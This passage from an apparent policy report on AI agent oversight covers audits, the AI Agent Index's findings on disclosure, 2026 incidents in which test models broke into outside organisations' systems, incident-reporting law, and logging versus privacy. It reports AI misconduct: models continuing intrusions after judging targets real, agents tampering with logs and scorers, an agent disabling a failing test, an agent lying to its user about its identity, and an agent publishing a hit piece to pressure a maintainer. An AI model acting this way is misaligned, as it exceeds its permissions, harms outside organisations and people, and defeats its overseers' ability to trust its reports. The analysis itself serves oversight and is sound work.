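In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (Global Security Mag, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up, and notes that banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. More money may not solve this quickly. METR raised about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

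AI tools can do much of the reading, with the drawbacks that the Hugging Face investigation revealed. Auditors could reduce those drawbacks by using a model from a different developer and by hiding known cases of misbehaviour in the material to test whether the model flags them. The investigators' report doesn't make clear whether they were free to use other companies' models. Auditors can also ask a narrower question, such as whether the monitors cover a particular kind of run, which six people can check even though they can't read everything that Anthropic's agents do.

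The wholesale company's auditor would have an easier job. Ines's task left a few dozen log entries at most, which one person could read in an hour. But the auditor would also need a rule for judging them. Without one, the auditor could report exactly what the library updater did but would have no basis for calling it wrong.

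## What developers publish before release and after incidents

Few of the people an agent affects will commission an audit, so they depend on what developers publish, mainly standing documentation and incident reports. Standing documentation describes an agent in general, including what it is built from, what it can do and how it performed in tests. A wholesale company would read this before giving an agent access to its invoices. An incident report describes one thing that went wrong, and the people who need it most are those whose systems or data the agent accessed.

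### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and then screened them. To be included, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be open to the public, general in purpose and usable without programming skills, and it needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

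Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied and only four made substantive comments. The researchers found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Gaps were much more common on safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

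Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website. The Index's paper names four products with their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), though one of its case studies counts only two.

Ten of the 30 agents gave users detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could run autonomously had no such documentation. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

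Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three agents (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about such testing for 23. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, but published capability benchmark scores for nine.

A developer with an empty field may still have done testing. Companies that sell to businesses may share results privately with customers, and the researchers could have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. But Karl's customer can't read a private report, so the count is a fair measure of what outsiders can see.

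The Index also covers only what developers had published when it was compiled. They have since published more about whole agents, including Anthropic's tests of auto mode and OpenAI's description of Auto-review in the system card for Astra. Both companies were already among the most open in the Index, so these additions are weak evidence of how much other developers now disclose.

### Why a document about a model does not describe an agent

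Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the agents' makers often cite the model's system card. That card describes how the model behaved in tests by the model's developer, with the tools and instructions that developer chose. An agent adds a harness, tools, stored information, permissions and sometimes sub-agents, each of which can change what the model does and how much damage a mistake causes.

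In the case of the disabled test, for example, a system card might report how often the model tampers with failing tests. But the wholesale company could not learn from it that a sub-agent gets every available tool by default, or that the harness lets agents edit project files without asking. Those are facts about the product, and they largely determined what happened.

Responsibility for the missing facts is often split among the model's developer, the company that sells the agent product and the customer who configures it. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the Index's case studies, lets businesses build agents from templates on top of OpenAI's models. Actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. Because HubSpot's customer chooses the configuration, OpenAI can't describe it, and the customer has no way to inspect the model. Staufer and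 colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on the model's documentation alone may get false assurance.

In 2025, security researchers found that the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. Testing the model in a plain chat window could easily miss this weakness, because the danger comes from combining untrusted pages with access to the user's accounts. The Index found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

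A developer can state which combination of tools and permissions it tested, even though it cannot test them all. A useful document for an agent would name the model and harness version, list the default tools and permissions (including those of sub-agents), explain how to stop a run, and report tests of that exact configuration. The developer would also need to publish a new edition whenever a default changed. For example, a model's system card would not have shown Claude Code's switch to auto mode.

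Legal disclosure requirements have so far also applied to models rather than the agents built on them. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require a company that builds an agent on someone else's model to publish anything.

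### How long developers took to disclose incidents

In 2026 several developers acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during training or testing. The next table gives the dates, which are in Australian time for the Medicare case.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
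| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had found the breach itself | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for two of the three | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | No date given | No date given | About 19 September | The press; Google then confirmed it |

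Only Anthropic made its own case public before anyone else did. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, an article on a Russian news site, mentions the Google case and names Meta as another developer that has admitted an intrusion this year. It doesn't date Meta's case or say what the model did or who first reported it, so we can't work out how long disclosure took.

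#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an experimental model, which it never intended to release, to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had trouble finding the figure and then took unauthorised actions. While still looking for the figure, the model found a way to run commands on the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

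Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The company emailed an inbox for security tips from the public 29 days later. Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours after it was sent and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

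The widely reported delay of 84 days runs from 18 June, the date of the breach in US time, to 10 September in Australian time. With both dates in Australian time, the delay is 83 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to the first 54 of those days.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

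#### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It found that Claude had broken into a real organisation in six of them (about 1 in 23,500), across three separate incidents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) explains that the tests asked Claude to find secret data on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

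In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 got into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after concluding that the company was probably real. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for the open connection, but less so for a model that kept attacking despite evidence that the target was real.

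Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and sent notices three days later. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it made the incidents public.

The models also reached systems outside the three organisations. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and in another a research model scanned about 9,000 online targets. O'Neill and Ghaffary point out in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic did not name the organisations. Withholding the names protects them from embarrassment and further attacks, but it leaves readers with only Anthropic's account.

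#### Where the time went

| Incident | Before the developer knew | From discovery to notice | From discovery to publication | From event to publication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic, earliest breach | 85–114 days | 3 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 111–141 days |

The ranges arise because Anthropic's earliest breach and Google's case are dated only to the month. Anthropic acted much faster than OpenAI once it knew, but it took so long to notice its earliest breach that the public learned of it after about as long a delay as in OpenAI's case. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the three months before Anthropic noticed. These are only the cases that came to light, so we can't calculate a typical delay from them.

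### What the laws count as an incident

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. It recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, which means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage;
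- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

An agent that breaks into someone else's computers during a test will usually fall outside all four. In the Medicare case, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The model got past a government's restrictions but, according to the published account, did not deceive OpenAI. Anthropic's models treated what they had been told about the tests as true, and they deceived outsiders rather than Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack comes closer because the agents tried to tamper with logs, but METR thinks they were mostly targeting the scorer, and a lawyer would still have to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

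New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. Its definitions are largely the same, so an intrusion too minor to report in California generally won't have to be reported in New York either.

The EU's AI Act offers a better chance of catching these cases. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice that accompanies the Act adds deadlines and expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed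 the code. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

Anthropic's breaches look like cyberattacks in any ordinary sense, and the code has no general exception for tests. However, a regulator might not consider a breach serious if it exposed only aggregate statistics. The Act's duties also apply to models placed on the European market, and the model in the Medicare case and one of Anthropic's three models were never meant for sale. The code expects companies to manage risks during development too, but it is unsettled whether they must therefore report an intrusion by an unreleased model.

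Suppose, however, that all three sets of rules had applied to the Medicare breach, and that OpenAI's clock started on 12 August.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery (24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury) | 27 August |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 15 August |
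| EU code of practice | 5 days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |

OpenAI's email would have missed all three deadlines. Anthropic's notices, sent on the third day, would have met the shortest one. But these rules require a report to a regulator, not to the organisation whose systems the agent entered, so OpenAI could have complied with such a rule without Services Australia knowing anything about the incident. California also exempts the reports from its public records law.

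Australia is considering a broader reporting duty. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That wording would cover an agent under test, even if it did no serious harm. The recommendations set no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

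Under a definition this broad, regulators could receive a great many reports about agents that merely read a badly protected page. A sensible threshold might be whether the agent got past an access control or used credentials that nobody had given it. This would exclude ordinary browsing but include the case at Victoria's health department, where OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key, though OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be available.

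### Whether delay is justified

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting did not produce an accurate account. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. If the account was going to need correcting anyway, Services Australia would have been better off with a rough version in August.

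Containment is a stronger reason to delay publication, because announcing a weakness before its owner has repaired it makes it easier for others to exploit. The messages tabled in parliament show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would go public before they were ready. But notifying the owner privately carries little risk of exploitation, and the owner can't start the repair without being told.

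Whether a report helps imitators also depends on what it contains. Anthropic's models mostly used weak passwords and services that required no login, so describing these methods would give attackers nothing new. The agents that reached Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, so it makes sense to withhold the technical details until a fix exists. Neither case required keeping the breach itself secret.

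Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties in Australia, where its agent apparently broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but it could not have been sure of that in August. Australia is now considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such behaviour, which would give the next company more reason not to report an incident. The government expects to offset this by giving companies that report in time some protection from penalties. That seems fair, provided the protection covers companies that discover an incident late and not those that decide to conceal one.

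One reason to notify an affected organisation quickly is that it can then close the gap, change its passwords and check its logs before it deletes them. It may also have legal duties. Under European data protection law, for example, an organisation must report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The two organisations Anthropic reached could not begin any of this until the notice arrived.

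Disclosing incidents also helps other developers. Anthropic found its own breaches within three days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and might not have looked for them otherwise.

Developers could meet most of the objections by giving private notice within a few days and publishing once the weakness is closed or a fixed time limit has passed. Anthropic did both within a week. The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI had a better contact than a public inbox, since its chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry wants to go further and place independent experts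 inside AI companies to report incidents themselves.

Reporting deadlines that start at discovery could, on their own, discourage companies from looking for incidents. Regulators could counter this by also requiring developers to search the records of their agents' runs at regular intervals. Both reviews this summer depended on such records. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs to find what its model had done in June, and could not have reported any of it if it had deleted the records.

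## What the law requires to be recorded, and the limits set by privacy

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs, but only for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Data protection law applies to almost any log that identifies a person, and it limits what an organisation may keep.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer.

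| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
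| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. It specifies fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant, so an agent's log might meet the minimum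 without showing which agent created which sub-agent. However, a provider would struggle to explain how anyone could monitor sub-agents without that information. The article doesn't mention tamper evidence, and it doesn't require the full text of everything the system reads, so a fairly sparse log may be enough.

The retention duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. When a harness runs on the customer's machine, the deployer alone may control the log. If a sub-agent calls an outside service, whoever holds that service's records may have no duty to keep them.

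Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, which is sensible given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. But a stop button that halts the orchestrator and leaves its background sub-agents running would hardly meet the requirement that people be able to stop the system.

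Technical standards should eventually supply the missing detail. Under the Act, a provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers, once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Two standards that deal with logging were still drafts at the start of 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European Commission gave the lateness of the standards as a main reason for postponing the duties. Without a cited standard, a provider has to justify its own choice of fields to log, and auditors may disagree about whether that choice was adequate.

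### When a general-purpose agent is high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A coding agent that repairs an invoicing program is not on the Annex III list, so none of the duties in the table applies to Ines's task. They will still not apply in 2028, even if a disabled test costs the company's customers a great deal of money.

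Karl's task could become high-risk more easily. Reminders aren't listed in Annex III, but he might also ask the agent which customers the company should still allow to buy on credit. Annex III includes systems intended to assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", which would cover any of the wholesale company's customers who are sole traders. Assessing a limited company would fall outside the list.

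If the developer never intended the agent for credit checks, the wholesale company would take on the provider's duties under Article 25 by using the agent that way. It would then be responsible for the design of a log that someone else's harness writes. The developer would have to cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose agents therefore have a reason to rule this out in their terms.

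An exception covers systems that do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment, provided they don't profile people. An agent that files job applications by date would probably qualify. An agent told only to "sort out" the same applications might rank the candidates, even though nobody at the company had decided to use AI for recruitment. If the company logged only the uses it had identified as high-risk, it would have no record of how this happened. A company that can't prevent such a shift should log all its agents' work.

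### What a full log contains about other people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version cover information about any identifiable person. Suppose Karl's agent searches the billing inbox before sending reminders, to see who has already replied. It opens an email from a customer's bookkeeper, who apologises for paying late and explains that she has been in hospital.

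If the harness logs full results, the company has another copy of the bookkeeper's medical news, in a system that its programmers can search. A sub-agent's transcript may contain a third copy. She has never used the agent and probably doesn't know it exists. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) recommends that, before giving an agent access to an inbox, organisations decide what data it needs, on what legal basis, and how they will inform the people affected. The bookkeeper may be informed only through a privacy notice on the company's website.

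#### Purpose and minimisation

An organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it collected them for, or for compatible ones. The wholesale company can reasonably keep logs to protect its systems and investigate errors, but it couldn't then search the bookkeeper's email for signs that her employer was in financial trouble. Agents make such limits harder to follow. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists "purpose creep" among the risks that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, associates with open-ended tasks.

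The log also shows what Ines asked for and when, which requests she approved and how long she took. Using it to judge her performance would be a new purpose that the company would have to justify and tell her about. If the company had a model read the logs to evaluate its staff, that model would be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers. In Germany, the works council has a say over any technical equipment that can monitor employees. Staff who think their manager reads every prompt may also switch to private accounts, which would leave the company with no log of what they do there.

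Data minimisation means keeping only what the purpose requires. The company needs times, agents, tools and file names to trace the disabled test, but no customer data. It needs an invoice number to trace the doubled tax. Neither investigation requires a record of the bookkeeper's hospital stay. However, the company can't always know in advance what an investigator will need. If the bookkeeper's email had contained a hidden instruction that redirected the agent, the email's text would have been the most important evidence in the log.

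#### Access and erasure

The bookkeeper can ask the company for a copy of her data and an explanation of how it uses them. For someone outside the company, this is one of the few legal ways to find out what an agent did. In the *Pankki S* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank customer could learn when and why the bank had consulted his data, but usually not which employees had done so. By analogy, the company would probably have to tell the bookkeeper that it opened her email on a certain date to check for replies, without naming Karl. Her employer has no such right because it is a company. A longer log means the company has to search more text and remove more data about other people from the copy.

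She can also ask the company to erase her data. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal duty or a legal claim, so it could keep the relevant entries while a customer disputes a bill. Simply wanting a complete history is a much weaker reason to refuse.

A current case about a church register raises a similar problem. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, a man who had left the Catholic Church wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its register of baptisms. The diocese only crossed out his entry, leaving it legible. On 1 October an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave the non-binding opinion that the church must obscure the identifying details if the national court finds erasure necessary. It could keep the date and place if these no longer identified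 him.

A company could treat an agent's log the same way, keeping the entry that the agent opened an email at 14:05 and removing the sender and the text. In a hash-chained log, the removal would look like tampering if the chain covered the text itself. The harness can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. It should mix a random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could identify a short item, such as an email address, by checking guesses against the fingerprint.

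The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR sets no fixed period for logs. A company therefore has to choose how long to keep the logged text and be able to justify that choice to two regulators who may disagree.

### What regulators asked for in late 2026

The UK has no equivalent of Article 12, but the ICO is working out what data protection law requires of agents. It opened a call for evidence on 8 October and closed it on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence under six themes, plus seven general questions. (National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) gives a total of 45 questions.)

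The ICO asks about several measures discussed in earlier sections, including how organisations record an agent's identity alongside its actions in tamper-evident logs. It also asks about summaries after each task and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. As with Ines's closing report, the task summaries are more reliable if the harness compiles them than if the agent does.

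According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO wants "a clear way to identify when an agent is operating" and suggests that deployers register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It also doubts that one general explanation before a task starts is enough, and accepts that further notices may add friction. People quickly learn to click through permission requests, so adding notices could easily reduce the attention each one gets.

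The ICO's requests contain the same conflict that the wholesale company faces. An audit trail showing whose data an agent used is itself a large collection of personal data, and TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO also worries about agents using more personal information than a task needs. In January, the ICO suggested that organisations may need a separate system to read logs and intervene, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Such a system would need wide access to the logs. Fairness and purpose limitation is the theme that bears most directly on later uses of a log, but it has the fewest requests, three compared with eight on transparency.

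The answers will feed into guidance that the ICO plans to publish in spring 2027, according to a post by one of its executive directors, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). They will also inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Until then, companies have the ICO's expectations and the general law to guide them.

#### The regulators' letter and Meta's Muse

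On 16 November the ICO and the regulators for competition, financial services and communications published a joint letter to ministers. The website of the forum through which the four cooperate describes it as an update on their work and on what they expect of companies that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). According to Legal 500's summary, the regulators expect companies to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess the product when it changes. The regulators complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

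The emphasis on product changes is useful for agents because an update that lets an agent read a new source, or removes a confirmation step, can change what the company needs to log and whom it needs to inform, even if the product's name and purpose stay the same.

Meta launched Muse, the assistant that Amazon had blocked in September, in the UK on 24 November. The competition regulator had been in talks with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The competition regulator still intends to examine how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, so that the ICO can examine the technology, user experience and feedback as the product develops.

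The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) gives no details of what Meta will report, how often, or whether the public will see any of it. The scheme is voluntary, but the ICO has legal powers to demand information if Meta stops cooperating. The scheme's main value is probably that the ICO gets information before it has grounds for an investigation. But unless the ICO can also inspect the records behind Meta's reports, it is in much the same position as an auditor who reads only a company's own risk report.

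Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that some respondents to the regulators' work on consumers and AI asked for traceable logs of agents' actions, because it is hard to tell who is responsible when several agents take part. Muse deals with retailers, travel companies and other businesses, so one purchase can leave records with several companies.

#### The Global Privacy Assembly

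Data protection authorities from around the world adopted a resolution on "Privacy-protective agentic AI" at their annual assembly in Brussels in November. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, proposed it, and the ICO co-sponsored it. The resolution affirms that data protection duties apply to agents and stresses human oversight, according to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* (2026), an Italian article based on the authorities' own accounts. The assembly can't make law, so the resolution sets no new deadline for companies. But it makes it harder for a company to argue that an agent's autonomy puts it outside existing rules, because authorities that enforce those rules have jointly rejected that argument.

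### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A company can reduce the amount of personal data in its logs in several ways, but each makes some investigations harder.

The simplest option is to record the action and the resource without the content. The log would show that Karl's agent opened message 5182 at 14:05, but not the message's text. This loses very little information about Ines's task, because the company's code history holds the test file before and after the change. It loses a lot when an email contains a hidden instruction, because a fingerprint of the message in the log helps only if the mailbox still holds the original. For the content of the agents' own decisions, the log is the only record. In the simulations by Zhu and Pu, models given only general fields almost never found the step where an error began.

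Replacing names with codes in a log protects people's identities from casual readers while letting an investigator follow one person's data. Someone has to keep the list that links codes to names, and a company that holds both the list and the log must still treat the log as personal data. EU governments agreed in October on a negotiating position that would clarify when a person remains identifiable after their name is replaced, but it isn't law yet.

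Another option is to keep the content for a short time and the basic fields for longer. The incidents of 2026 suggest roughly how long the content is needed. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack within about nine days, but took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 85 to 114 days to find its earliest one. If the companies had deleted content after 30 days, only the Hugging Face investigation would have had the full text. Keeping it for six months would have covered all three. Those were developers' test runs, though, and an office inbox contains far more private material, so a shorter period is easier to defend there.

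The company could keep the full text longer when a monitor flags a run or a customer complains. Investigators would still lose the text for problems nobody had noticed, and those problems are often the reason for an investigation.

Staged access leaves the content in place but restricts who can read it. Karl's manager might see only counts and error rates, while a security analyst sees actions and resources. An investigator could open the text of one delegation after giving a reason, and the system would log that too. This slows urgent work, and it works best when investigators already know where to look. The agents that attacked Hugging Face appeared in the records as separate runs, and an investigator allowed to open only one or two of them could have missed that they were working together. When investigators suspect that agents are acting as a group, the rules need to allow a wider search,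 perhaps by software that shows people only the matching passages.

Access rules also have to cover outsiders. Legal 500 advises companies that connect their services to someone else's agent to agree in the contract on which records each side can use to show what the user asked for and what the agent did. An auditor may also need to read some of the logged text, which can include advice from a company's lawyers if the agent reads the company's mail. Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026) notes a tension between detailed audit trails and legal privilege, the right to keep such advice confidential.

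Encryption can enforce these rules, so the company doesn't have to rely on staff to follow them. The harness encrypts the content, and the company splits the key among, for example, its security team, a staff representative and an outside auditor, so that decrypting the content takes any two of them. This prevents a curious manager from reading Ines's prompts and the company from quietly looking through them before a dispute. Destroying the key also erases every copy of the text, including backups.

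Encryption protects the content more strongly than the other options, but an investigator must decrypt the text before searching it for a phrase. If two key holders lose their parts, the evidence can't be recovered. If one key covers a whole run, erasing the bookkeeper's email also erases the rest of the run's content. A separate random key for each item avoids this but leaves the company with many more keys to protect. Monitors would have to read the text before the harness encrypts it, so the company would still need to justify automated reading.

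The wholesale company could reasonably keep the basic fields for at least six months and encrypted content for about three months, with longer retention for disputed runs. It should also ask whether the agent needed the bookkeeper's email. Karl's agent needed only senders and dates to find out who had replied. If the mail tool had returned only those, her hospital stay would not have reached the log, and the log would still have held everything an investigator needed to look into the reminder.

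## Covert manipulation and what the public fears

So far, the people outside the wholesale company have had to deal with a wrong bill and an extra copy of a private email. An agent could also secretly try to change what they believe or do, which gives people another reason to want agents to be transparent. The strength of that reason depends on who is hiding what from whom.

### What makes influence covert manipulation

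Covert manipulation is influence that works by hiding its source, purpose or method from the person it targets. This definition follows philosophers who treat hiddenness as the mark of manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that people are aware of being persuaded or coerced but not of being manipulated. Others object that manipulation can be open, as when someone makes a friend feel guilty. The narrower term "covert manipulation" avoids that dispute. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) draws on the same literature to argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose.

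Influence counts as covert manipulation only if it works partly because something is hidden. A useful test is whether the influence would weaken if the person learned the hidden fact. If a company forgets to put its name on a newsletter, for example, the source is hidden, but readers would probably react the same way if they knew it.

Suppose Karl's agent is trying to get a customer to pay an overdue invoice. Offering a discount for payment by Friday is open persuasion. Falsely claiming that a debt collector already has the file is a lie. Asking for the doubled tax is an error, because nothing in the agent's task called for misleading anyone. But if the agent poses as a fellow customer on a trade forum and warns that the wholesaler cuts off late payers, that is covert manipulation. Even if the warning is true, the customer would take it less seriously on learning that it came from the creditor.

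When a language model writes a misleading message, manipulation can be hard to tell from error because nobody can rely on the model's account of what it intended. An investigator can instead check whether concealing information helped the agent finish its task and whether the agent planned to conceal it.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act forbids the most harmful forms. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

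- It uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

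The ban probably would not cover the forum post, because paying a genuine debt a week early is hardly a significant harm. Much covert manipulation therefore falls outside the article. Under the Act's recitals, the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. It is less clear whose purpose "purposefully" refers to if an agent chose a deceptive method that nobody had asked for.

Article 5 doesn't require anyone to keep records, either. An authority that suspects a breach needs evidence of the technique and its effect, but the Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems.

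### When an agent misleads its own user

Agents sometimes give their users false reports. One agent, for example, pretended for seven hours to be a different model. Some false reports are errors, but others fit the definition of covert manipulation because the user would have acted differently if they had known the truth.

Transparency helps most here, because the user or deployer can usually access the changed files and the harness's log and has good reason to read them. An agent that talks its overseer out of a correct suspicion is a harder case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems with misaligned goals could use persuasion on the people who audit them, though their experiments did not test this.

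### When an agent puts pressure on someone else

#### Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the program, turned it down. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) writes that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

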